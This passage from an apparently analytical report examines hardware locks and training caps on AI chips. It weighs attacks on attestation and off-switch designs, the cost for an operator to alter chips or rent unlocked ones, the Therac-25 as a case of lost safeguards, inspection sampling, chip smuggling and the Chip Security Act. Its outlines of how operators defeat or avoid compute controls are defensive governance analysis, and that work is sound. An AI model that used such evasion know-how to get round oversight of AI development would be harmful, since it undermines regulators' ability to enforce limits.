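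### The vendors' replies

AMD and Intel do not dispute the 2025 results. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside the scope of its protected mode. AMD gave the same answer to Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also puts such attacks out of scope. In a separate notice, Intel advises anyone relying on attestation to find out how well the machines are physically protected.

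These replies make sense for ordinary cloud customers. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's protected mode, explains that the customer need not trust the company that runs the server's software, but must trust whoever houses the machine not to attack it physically. One company usually does both. A bank renting servers from a large cloud provider can accept this, because the provider would lose far more than it would gain by opening the machines. But a regulator cannot trust Firm B in this way, because Firm B houses the machines and is also the party that the cap restrains.

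Some customers had already relied on attestation where the operator had reason to cheat. BuilderNet, part of the system behind the cryptocurrency Ethereum, uses Intel's TDX and processes millions of dollars a month. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and trade ahead of other users without detection.

An attacker does not always need physical access to the server. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's protected mode. Whoever controls the server interferes with its start-up so that the security checks pass even though important memory protections are missing. The attacker can then read and change protected memory and forge valid attestation reports. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes a second attack, Skyfall, that also exposes data in this mode. *Insecure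 Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports using only software to extract the root secret behind an older AMD server processor's attestation keys. A regulator that depends on AMD's attestation should ask AMD which processors these attacks affect and whether an update fixes them.

Until new processors correct the physical weakness, the practical remedy is to accept statements only from known machines in guarded buildings. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain services are adopting this approach by checking where a processor is or listing the individual processors they trust. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations vouch for their own machines. But if Firm B vouched for its own, the regulator would again have to take Firm B's word, so someone else would have to guard or inspect the building.

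### An off-switch in thousands of places

The Xbox One's defences depended on one small program in one part of the chip. Petrie's embedded off-switch would instead spread the licence check across thousands of security blocks, each guarding an operation as simple as sending data left or right.

A block renews its allowance by generating a random 128-bit number and sending it out of the chip. The licensor then signs a licence that is valid only for that number. A recorded licence won't work later because the block will have generated a different number. Petrie calculates that even after five years of licensing a million chips twice a day, the chance of a new number matching any previous licence is about 10<sup>−25</sup>.

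In computer security, an attacker normally needs to succeed only once, so the defender has to stop every attack. Petrie argues that this design shifts the advantage to the defender, because an attacker has to defeat a great many blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

The 0.5% of chip area quoted earlier comes from counting transistors. A compact signature checker needs about 9,000 logic gates of four transistors each, or 36,000 transistors, and Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks therefore need 400 million of the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

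Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough once the block also has to resist power disturbances and avoid leaking information through its power use. This doubt is reasonable because the signature checker leaves only 4,000 for everything else. But even if each block needed five times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would take up only 2.5% of the chip, so area is unlikely to decide whether the design works.

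The blocks may not fail independently. Suppose a power disturbance defeats any one block 1% of the time, the same rate as each of the two disturbances in the Xbox One attack. If ten blocks had to fail in the same attempt, and they failed independently, the odds would be one in 10<sup>20</sup>. But if each block stayed open once defeated, an attacker could defeat all 10,000 one at a time in about a million attempts, no more than the Xbox One research took. Petrie proposes detectors that would reset a block's allowance after a disturbance, and random timing so that one disturbance could not defeat many blocks at once. The strength of the design may depend on these details, and nobody has tested them in a chip.

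A logical mistake in the shared design, a stolen licence key, or a route through the chip that no block controls would defeat every block at once. Petrie therefore suggests using several designs on the same chip, including some with different cryptography and some with none. Auditors would examine the layout for uncontrolled routes, then take apart a sample of finished chips to confirm that the factory built them as designed.

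The alternative is to put the lock in a single sealed module, as the flexHEG proposal does. Ansari points out that a single enclosure is easier to strengthen because designers can concentrate their defences on it, but an attacker then has only one thing to defeat. Petrie mentions enclosures as an additional defence for the off-switch.

Ansari rates hardware off-switches as still lacking a working prototype. Their resistance to attack aside, it is also untested whether thousands of blocks would complicate the chip's layout and how often a faulty block would stop lawful work. Licensing also requires sending data out of secure data centres. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes, apparently per chip, but 10,000 blocks with 128-bit numbers would produce 160 kilobytes. A network could easily carry that, but the operator of an isolated site may not be willing to let that much out unread.

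O'Gara and colleagues reported from a 2024 workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers that protecting chips against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, was still an open challenge. CNAS recommends starting with a public prize for finding security flaws in today's AI chips. The first products with stronger physical protection are not the accelerators that train large models. TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* reports that in November 2026 AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips, which run AI in security-critical equipment. Amir (2026) reports in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* that the protection covers the back of the silicon, a side from which attackers can probe a chip. AMD's announcement does not show how well the protection would hold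 up against people trying to break it.

### The cost of unlocking 10,000 chips

Suppose Firm B finds an attack that takes eight hours per chip. The figure is assumed, but the Xbox One makes it plausible. At one attempt per second, with a one-in-10,000 chance of success each time, an attacker would have about a 94% chance of succeeding within eight hours.

Altering all 10,000 chips would take 80,000 hours, or a year's work for 40 people. At $100 an hour, the labour would cost $8 million. If one chip in ten broke, Firm B would lose another $30 million of equipment. The total of $38 million is about 13% of what the chips cost, and a firm that badly wanted to escape the cap might accept that.

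The result depends heavily on how long the attack takes per chip. If Firm B had to edit 10,000 security blocks on each chip, at an assumed hour per block, the labour would cost $1 million for a chip worth $30,000. But if the attack can be repeated in software after one success, it costs almost nothing per chip. A supplier who describes a lock as "tamper-resistant" should therefore be able to say how long the best known attack takes on the second chip, after the attacker has learned from the first.

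Petrie designs for an opponent much richer than Firm B, one running a secret $1 billion project to unlock at least 10,000 chips. With 10,000 chips, the project could spend $100,000 on each, more than three times the assumed price. Such a project would make sense only for someone who could not buy unlocked chips.

### Tamper evidence and inspection

Ansari argues that a lock does not need to be tamper-proof to be useful, because different attackers have different limits. Commercial firms will mostly look for flaws in software and licensing, which signed firmware and secure boot can address. Well-funded non-state groups may attack selected chips physically. States can edit circuits in specialised laboratories, but Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a state to do this to thousands of chips. The greater danger is that a state introduces a hidden flaw during design or manufacture,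 because this would affect an entire production run.

For firms and non-state groups, then, the lock only has to cost more to get round than to obey. For states, an attack should leave evidence that inspectors can find. The argument is persuasive for attacks that need a laboratory and weeks of work per chip. But at eight hours per chip, the lock fails Ansari's cost test if escaping the cap is worth more than $38 million to Firm B. The cap would then depend on inspectors finding the altered chips.

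Inspectors do not have to examine them all. If a fraction *f* of the chips are altered, and inspectors recognise an altered chip with probability *r*, then the probability of finding at least one among *n* chips chosen at random is approximately

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − *fr*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With 5% of the chips altered and perfect recognition, inspecting 60 gives 1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 95%.

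| Altered chips among 10,000 | Detection if inspectors recognise every altered chip | Detection if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 500 | 95% | 78% |
| 100 | 45% | 26% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.3% |

If inspectors can recognise only half of the altered chips, they need to check about 119 chips instead of 60 to still have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the attack leaves no mark, they can't detect it by inspecting more chips.

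A cap on very large training runs should be easy to protect in this way. At the speed assumed earlier, 500 altered chips would need almost 16 years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and 5,000 would need about 19 months, so altering 500 would gain Firm B nothing. To benefit, Firm B would have to alter most of its chips, and inspectors would then almost certainly find an altered chip after examining a handful.

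This reasoning fails if altering one chip can let the others exceed the limit. In Petrie and Aarne's counting scheme, each chip relies on logs from other chips. A single altered chip could pass on a half-trained model with an almost empty log, and the unaltered chips would start counting from near zero. The chance of finding that chip in a sample of 60 is 0.6%. A regulator should therefore base the sample size on how many chips an operator would have to alter to defeat the limit.

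Inspectors also have to look beyond the AI chips. The boards used in TEE.fail and DDRop fit between the server's processor and its memory, so the AI chip would show no marks. Firm B could also remove the board before a visit. With DDRop, an attacker can restore the original contents of a victim's protected memory afterwards. Mior needs no board. A stolen attestation key would remain useful long after the server looked normal again.

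For these reasons, occasional inspection of seals is a weak safeguard by itself. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from MIRI, a US research institute concerned with AI risk, proposes a design that requires guards, access controls and inspection. Inspectors would confirm that the equipment is wired correctly but would not have to examine the chips in depth, and the design does not rely solely on seals or signing keys. It can also use existing AI hardware, so a regulator could start before anyone had built an off-switch.

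The inspectors, not Firm B, must choose the sample from a complete list of the chips. Chips that Firm B cannot present for inspection should count as altered, because otherwise it could report altered chips as lost. The inspectors also need access, which is a matter for law and contracts. If Firm B refuses to let them in, they can infer that something is probably wrong but cannot find out what. The licensor can then stop issuing licences, and the chips will stop working unless Firm B has already defeated the licence check.

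## Checking whether successors can simply avoid the lock

An inspector could find all 10,000 of Firm A's chips working properly even if the cap restrained nobody. The next designer can leave the cap out of the next product, and an operator can do its largest training runs on other hardware, without either having to defeat the lock.

### The Therac-25

Radiotherapy provides a well-documented case of a safeguard missing from the next product. Some machines can treat a patient with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, the machine fires an electron beam about 100 times stronger at a target, and a filter then absorbs much of the output. A turntable moves the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode. If the strong beam comes on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient receives a massive overdose.

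Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) developed the Therac-6 and Therac-20 with a French partner, CGR. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) explains that both were older CGR machines with a computer added for convenience. They could run without the computer, and they kept the usual hardware interlocks, which are circuits and mechanical devices that block the beam when something is out of place. AECL designed its next model, the Therac-25, around the computer from the start, gave much of the safety checking to software, and "decided not to duplicate all the existing hardware safety mechanisms and interlocks".

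AECL's March 1983 safety analysis put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10<sup>−11</sup>, without giving a reason for the figure. The analysis apparently covered only hardware failures. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices*, a later account, that the analysis left out the software even though safety depended almost entirely on it.

AECL installed eleven Therac-25s. Between June 1985 and January 1987, patients received massive overdoses in six known accidents. The best understood happened in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electron. The software could miss a change made that fast. One part of the program moved the turntable for electrons while another kept the beam settings for X-rays, and nothing compared the two. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's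 manual did not explain, and displayed a dose that was too low. The operator pressed the key to continue. The doctor had prescribed 180 rads (a unit of radiation dose), but later simulations suggested that the patient had received between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months later. The same error killed a second patient in Tyler that spring.

The Therac-20 contained the same error. At a training centre in Chicago, fuses and breakers on one of these machines tripped up to three times a week whenever a new class of students began using it, then stopped tripping for months. After the Tyler accidents, the centre's physicist, Frank Borger, traced the failures to the students' unusual ways of editing prescriptions. The error was only a nuisance there because circuits independent of the computer kept the beam off.

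The evidence doesn't suggest that successors removed the Therac-25's interlocks after the person who understood them left. One programmer wrote the machine's software over several years, with very little documentation, and left AECL in 1986. By then the machine had been on the market for more than three years and the accidents had begun, so the departure can't explain the missing interlocks. It did make the faults harder to investigate, since none of the AECL employees questioned in one lawsuit could describe the programmer's training or experience.

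No one seems to know whether AECL passed on the reasons for the interlocks, or how. Leveson and Turner could not obtain details of how AECL managed the software's development. There are signs of poor communication. AECL's partnership with CGR, whose machines had supplied the interlocks, lapsed in 1981, and AECL's quality assurance manager was apparently unaware that the Therac-25 reused some Therac-20 software. However, Leveson and Turner describe leaving out the interlocks as a decision, not an oversight.

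AECL seems not to have known that the Therac-20's interlocks had been making up for faulty software. Nobody else knew either until the Therac-25 hurt people, because on the Therac-20 the fault only blew fuses. A safeguard that works well may leave little evidence that it is needed, so the next designer sees its expense without knowing what harm it prevents.

After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL blamed a faulty switch. That November, more than four months before the first Tyler accident, Canada's radiation regulator wrote to AECL asking for additional hardware interlocks. AECL did not add hardware safeguards against software errors until the 1987 recall.

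The comparison with AI chips fails when a designer has a motive to remove the training cap. Nothing suggests that AECL wanted a less safe machine, so better knowledge might have changed its decision. A designer at Firm A who doesn't know why the chips have a cap might likewise keep it after reading a good explanation. But one who knows what the cap does, and has been losing sales because of it, would probably drop it anyway.

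### How the next chip could lose its cap

Firm A might leave the cap out of its next chip. It could also make a less obvious change, keeping the cap but enforcing it more weakly, as AECL did when it replaced interlocks with software checks. If the first chip counted operations in a circuit and the next one counts them in firmware, or leaves the count to a driver on the operator's computer, Firm A could still advertise a training cap.

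If Firm A reuses old firmware on a new chip, its own engineers could miss a change that weakens the cap. Suppose the cap's firmware relies on a counter that no software can alter. The next chip omits that counter to save space, and the firmware reads an ordinary debugging counter instead. The code is almost the same and passes the same tests, but anyone who can write to the debugging counter can now reset the total. Leveson and Turner warn that years of safe use do not make software safe in a new machine, because safety depends on the whole system.

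Buyers are unlikely to object. Aarne and Petrie note that chip makers usually rush to stay ahead of competitors and compromise on security testing as a result, while their customers can't easily judge the security of what they buy. A training cap is even harder to sell than security, because it restricts the customer who pays for it.

### Sources of unlocked computing

An operator can avoid the lock without waiting for the next chip, because nearly all of today's AI computing capacity is unlocked. In April, Epoch AI (2026) corrected its data on chip ownership. The correction implies a world total of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, a unit that counts each chip by its peak speed relative to an NVIDIA H100. If Firm A's chips match the H100, its 10,000 chips make up 0.05% of that total. At the speed assumed earlier, 1% of the world's stock could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations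 in about two weeks.

Older chips are getting easier to buy. In July 2026, a company opened a marketplace for two of the most common older chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs*. Older chips may also stay useful longer than their owners expected. Ornn, a company that sells data on computing prices, argues in *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* that demand for running open-weight models keeps older Nvidia chips profitable. The estimate that a chip generation loses its importance within about four years of its successor's launch applies to training the most advanced models, but old unlocked chips could matter for much longer for running finished models.

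A lock in one company's chips doesn't affect another's, so successors could switch makers, although the alternatives may be scarce. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while China legally received about a million chips from NVIDIA. Those figures are two years old, and the balance may have shifted.

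In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview published by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, Tavenner wrote that by one estimate smugglers had brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. She did not name the estimate, but it is probably the one in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which has a central figure of 466,000 chips and a 90% range of 211,000 to 1.1 million. Epoch AI also reports an estimate of 452,000 from the newsletter ChinaTalk, but that figure counts H100-equivalents rather than chips. Epoch AI's own estimate in H100-equivalents is 660,000, about 3% of the world's stock, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

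The range is wide because most smuggling probably goes undetected. Epoch AI started with court cases and press investigations alleging that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted in total. It guessed that such cases represent between 10% and 80% of all smuggling, so the true total could be 1.25 to 10 times the detected amount. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China by their likely sales, then blended the two results into a final estimate.

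Other evidence supports this scale but doesn't narrow the estimate much. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling would explain the gap, but so might differences in how the two countries keep records.

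Legal stocks of chips can be just as large. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 NVIDIA H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter mainland China.

An operator can also use rented chips remotely without possessing them. Epoch AI's smuggling figures exclude rented chips outside China. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, reportedly imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. Such rentals were generally legal at the time if neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China.

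Firm B could split one training run across several rented data centres instead of finding a single large one. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone will train a leading model across large numbers of home computers, and they would exempt consumer graphics cards from their scheme. They concede that malicious users could still adapt or run smaller models on these cards. Splitting a run among a few large data centres is a more serious possibility, but they say its feasibility is uncertain.

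**More efficient algorithms.** As training methods improve, developers can train more capable models under a fixed computation cap, so *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes lowering the threshold whenever a new model matches earlier performance with less computation. Aarne and Petrie are less worried, because the same improvements help developers with more chips, who should stay ahead and could use their stronger models for defence. Their argument is reassuring if the danger comes from the leading developer, but someone else having a better model matters little if the danger comes from a particular ability, such as helping to design a pathogen.

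### What it would cost Firm B to avoid the cap

The price of unlocked computing limits what the cap can achieve. On 28 November 2026, an H100 rented for $2.95 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). That falls between October's figures of $2.74 for actual transactions and $3.53 for the median advertised price, from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

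Suppose Firm B wants to train a model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, twice what the cap allows, and a rented H100 sustains the same 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second as Firm A's chips. The rent is the number of chip-hours multiplied by the hourly price:

(2 × 10<sup>26</sup>) ÷ (4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) ÷ 3,600 × $2.95 ≈ $410 million.

With 10,000 rented chips, the run would take 19 months, the same as on Firm B's own chips without the cap. During those months, Firm B could rent out its locked chips, since most customers never train anything close to 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If the cap reduced the chips' rental price by 10%, Firm B would earn back $369 million and the net cost would be $41 million.

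Firm B could halve that by training the model up to the cap on its own chips, then finishing the run on rented ones.

| How Firm B completes the run | Extra cost compared with having no cap |
|---|---|
| Rents unlocked chips and leaves its own idle | $410 million |
| Rents unlocked chips and rents out its own | $41 million |
| Alters all its own chips, at the cost estimated earlier | $38 million |
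| Trains up to the cap, moves the model to rented chips, then rents out its own | $20 million |

The cap is worth no more to Firm A, or to a regulator who relies on it, than the cost of the cheapest option for avoiding it. If escaping the cap is worth $100 million to Firm B, as assumed earlier, every option except the first would be profitable. The 10% discount is a guess, and the table leaves out the difficulty of finding 10,000 chips for 19 months and keeping them all busy. But a smaller discount, which seems likely if few customers care about the cap, would make avoidance even cheaper.

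Choosing older chips wouldn't cost Firm B extra either. In the same EconoTimes report, a newer B200 rents for $9.52 an hour, 3.2 times as much as an H100, but going by Epoch AI's conversions, it does only about 2.5 times as much work. On those figures, each operation costs less on the older chips.

Firm B might also wait. If the required computation halved every year, as in the earlier example, the model it wants today would fit under the cap in a year, without Firm B paying any rent. A fixed cap therefore only delays a patient operator.

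The cap is more effective against an operator who can't buy chips on the open market. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and such a buyer may not be able to get 10,000 of them in one place.

### Keeping the model inside locked chips

In their own proposal, Aarne and Petrie concede that if only some data centres have flexHEG modules, a developer willing to break the rules openly would also be willing to move its work to chips without them. They reply that the modules could encrypt a model's weights, as Petrie and colleagues describe, to keep them off unapproved hardware. A developer could then leave the locked chips only by abandoning the models on them.

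This would help Firm A by ruling out the $20 million option, because Firm B could no longer move a half-trained model to rented chips. Firm B's cheapest remaining option would be to alter the chips, at $38 million.

But the barrier is easier to break than the cap. To exceed the cap by altering chips, Firm B would generally have to alter most of them, while Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that extracting a model may require compromising only one device. If the eight-hour attack assumed earlier also exposed the weights, extraction would cost $800 in labour, and the $20 million option would be available again. The tamper-responding enclosure they want would make this harder, but Firm B could ruin 100 chips in failed attempts for $3 million. Repairing the chips later would not recover a model that had already been copied out.

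The barrier also doesn't affect models that were never inside it. A developer planning to exceed the cap could start on rented chips, which would cost $41 million in the example. Models whose weights are already public are outside the barrier too. Ornn found that the cheapest comparable open-weight model completes a task for about a fifth of what a closed one costs, so many users have little reason to want the closed model's weights. Someone with ordinary access to a locked model could also train an unlocked imitation on its answers, though the imitation might not match the original.

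Chips wear out, so the weights must eventually move to newer ones. If the designer of Firm A's next generation of chips leaves out the module, the owner of a valuable model must either persuade the key-holder to approve its release or lose the model. The key-holder would face heavy pressure to agree.

Keeping weights inside therefore works best when the model is well ahead of anything outside and whoever wants it can't afford to train an equivalent. A thief or a small company that took over Firm B's data centre might not be able to, since renting the hardware to repeat a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would cost about $205 million. This approach offers little protection against a large developer with money and time. Aarne and Petrie would combine it with separate evidence that nobody is doing large training runs elsewhere.

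### Catching avoidance early

The easiest precaution is to write down the reason for each lock. Leveson and Turner recommend recording the reasons for design decisions so that nobody later undoes them by accident. For Firm A's cap, the record should state what danger the cap addresses, which other safeguards depend on it, and which parts must stay in the circuit. It should also log every time the cap stopped a run. In Chicago, fuses blew because of a dangerous fault for as long as the centre had the machine, but nobody made the connection until after the deaths in Tyler. Firm A should give a copy of the record to someone outside the company in case new managers discard the original.

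Next, Firm A needs a rule that nobody may drop or weaken a lock without review. Leveson and Turner quote the medical physicist J. A. Rawlinson, who proposed that an independent panel analyse the safety of each new type of accelerator before anyone uses it. A similar panel for AI chips should compare the new design with the old one, lock by lock, and check whether each limit has moved from the circuit to firmware or from firmware to a setting. The panel should see the draft specification, because adding a missing circuit after production starts means redesigning the chip. The review must also cover software, which AECL's analysis did not.

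Such a rule would have forced AECL to explain its decision, though AECL might have gone ahead anyway. At Firm A, new managers could repeal the rule or ignore the panel. If the rule also requires Firm A to tell its customers and regulator about any change to a lock, repealing the rule would at least be a warning sign. Leveson and Turner describe a similar US Air Force programme, in which contractors must give users a report on a system's hazards and past failures, and update it if a design change affects safety. Leveson and Turner thought the full programme impractical for commercial products, but suggested that regulators might require manufacturers to provide similar information. None of this binds a rival chip maker that never had a cap.

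For operators, the most useful check is an inventory of unlocked chips, including rented ones. A contract by Firm B for 10,000 H100s would be an earlier and clearer sign of avoidance than anything an inspector could find on its locked chips. The inventory can ignore small holdings if the only concern is very large runs, because 1,000 H100s would need almost eight years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

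Aarne and Petrie propose using manufacturers' records to take a census of existing data-centre chips, then making random visits to confirm that the registered owner still has each chip and has not added it to an undeclared cluster. They expect high coverage because a few multinational companies hold most of these chips, but they admit that a government could make companies falsify their records. Owners might also return some unlocked chips to the manufacturers to have a module fitted.

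Location checks can make the inventory more reliable. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the US think tank IAPS, recommends combining a central registry with the reply-timing method described earlier. According to Tavenner, CSET compared this method with physical inspection in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and inspection never found more diverted chips per dollar than reply timing did. CSET still recommends inspections as a follow-up. Neither method would expose a lawful rental, because the chips would be where the registry lists them. To include rentals, the inventory needs the rental companies' customer records.

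Megaspeed's case shows how hard it can be to count chips. When NVIDIA audited the company in late 2025, it could not locate about 50,000 of the 136,000 chips. NVIDIA later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Purchase records can raise suspicion sooner. Grunewald describes a Bangkok firm that reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. The servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts in total. A registry that compared each order with the buyer's power supply could have flagged that purchase before the servers left the factory.

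## Binding successors by law, inspection and treaty

A chip accepts any firmware the key-holder signs, but a statute can make it an offence to sign firmware that lacks the training cap. The law can also require the next designer to include the cap and forbid operators from tampering with it.

Firm A could start with a contract in which Firm B promises to leave the cap alone. If an investor buys all of Firm B, the promise still binds Firm B, because it is the same company. But if Firm B sells only its chips, the buyer has promised nothing. Lexmark, a printer maker, faced the same problem. It sold cartridges at a discount to customers who agreed to use them once and not resell them, and it put a microchip in each cartridge to block reuse. Other companies bought the empty cartridges, got around the microchips, and refilled and resold the cartridges. In 2017, the US Supreme Court ruled that Lexmark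 could not use its patents to stop them, because its patent rights in a cartridge ended when it sold that cartridge. If Lexmark had a contract claim, it was against the original customers.

Public rules can follow the chips further, but each kind reaches different successors:

| Rule | Key-holder | Next designer | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract between Firms A and B | Only if Firm A also makes a promise | No | Firm B, but not a buyer of its chips |
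| Export rule | For chips going abroad | For chips going abroad | Mainly when chips cross a border or change hands |
| Duty to report large training runs | No | No | Yes |
| Treaty with inspections | If its state joins | If its state joins | If its state joins |

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, a US bill that Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in 2025, would set an export rule to catch smuggling and would not limit training. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced on 26 March 2026 that it had advanced the bill (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). In June, Huizenga offered a revised version as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

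The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) defines a chip security mechanism as "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism". It gives these options:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a company with US headquarters or another that the Commerce Department considers reliable
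- location checks that time the chip's replies to a trusted server
- anything else that Commerce finds can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

Only the location check has to involve the chip itself, so an exporter might comply by sending an auditor to count the chips. None of the named options limits what the chip will do, so none is a hardware lock in the sense used here. The company statements also depend on who owns the data centre. A US company's statements qualify only if it keeps continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. If it sold the site to a foreign buyer, Commerce would have to decide whether to trust the buyer or require another mechanism.

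The Secretary of Commerce chooses the mechanism after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, and may choose different ones for different regions and companies. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would need ten more staff at Commerce and cost $12 million through 2031. The new staff would complete the regulations, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and write reports to Congress.

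### Which successors the Act would reach

The June amendment covers the next designer fairly well. It applies to data-centre AI chips in certain export-control categories and to "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items", so Firm A could not avoid the requirement by renaming its next chip. But it applies only to chips that go to or move within a foreign country, so Firm A could leave the mechanism out of every chip it sold in the United States.

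The duty partly covers later owners abroad. It applies again when someone re-exports a chip or transfers it within a foreign country. US export law defines such a transfer as a change of end user or end use. If Firm B were in Malaysia and sold its chips to a neighbour, the chips would need a mechanism. An investor who bought all of Firm B's shares might not trigger the rule, because the chips would still belong to the same company.

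The amendment does not expressly forbid owners to tamper with the mechanism that confirms a chip's location. Commerce would have to add that prohibition in its regulations or in the conditions of an export licence. The amendment does allow Commerce to require reports when the mechanism fails to confirm the location, including when there is evidence that someone has tried to disable or spoof it.

If it did, a breach would violate the Export Control Reform Act, which allows civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction. Firm B could then be fined up to $600 million for its $300 million of chips. In the earlier deterrence example, adding this fine to the loss of the chips would lower the chance of detection that inspectors need from one in three to one in nine.

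Commerce could also record each exported chip's location and current user, and require information from anyone involved in its design, sale or physical security. These records would help trace a chip through several owners. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the record is optional and argues that it could later help verify a treaty. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound, because a chain of owners is hard to reconstruct if officials did not record it at the time.

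### From the committee text to the defence bill

The bill has become weaker since 2025. Rehman compares the original with the March 2026 committee text, and the June amendment loosens one more duty:

| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the basic mechanism | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Reports of failed checks and tampering | Required | Required | Commerce may require them |
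| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Adopting stronger mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Required | Optional | Optional |

The March text required mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable". The June version requires only that they be consistent with recommendations Commerce itself makes to Congress. A Secretary who disliked the law could therefore keep the requirements minimal by recommending very little. Rehman assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines, but gives no direct evidence.

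The House passed an earlier defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). A week before, a news item reproduced in *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) had said that the Senate's version would probably include the Chip Security Act too. Negotiators then produced a single text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which came out on 8 December.

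Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) reports that that text includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The bill had not become law by 9 December, when Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported that it was going to the House Rules Committee and would then need a final vote in both chambers.

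The December bill may differ from the June wording. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that negotiators had softened another chip measure in the same package. Anyone relying on the Act should check in particular whether the final text makes reports of tampering compulsory and whether it lets Commerce waive the whole requirement.

McGuire also described two provisions that go beyond tracking. One would ban exports of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, less than the chips' useful life. The other would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, which could cover the lawful rentals that location checks miss.

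### The dispute over feasibility and security

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip makers, has called such requirements "potentially infeasible". That objection is much stronger against a tamper-proof cap on training than against location checks, which the evidence suggests are feasible. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who once designed chips, told Reuters in May 2025 that the tracking technology was readily available and that NVIDIA's chips already contained much of it. That December, Reuters reported that NVIDIA had built software to estimate which country a chip was in and had demonstrated it privately. Customers could choose whether to install the software, so it would not bind an unwilling operator, but it shows that the basic check is possible.

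NVIDIA's public objection is about security. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quotes and responds to the company's summary of its position, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." In August 2025, NVIDIA argued that a built-in remote control would give hackers and hostile states a target and damage trust in American technology. Trust was already a concern by then, as China's internet regulator had summoned the company a few days earlier to explain alleged backdoor risks in a chip designed for the Chinese market.

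The Center for AI Safety Action Fund overstates the bill's protection when it replies that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. Under the June amendment, nothing in the Act may be construed to *direct* the Secretary to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Another clause leaves the Secretary's other enforcement powers intact. The Act would therefore not oblige any Secretary to demand a kill switch, but it may not prevent a later one from trying to do so under different authority. It also gives no support to Firm A's cap, because the cap hinders a chip's function by design.

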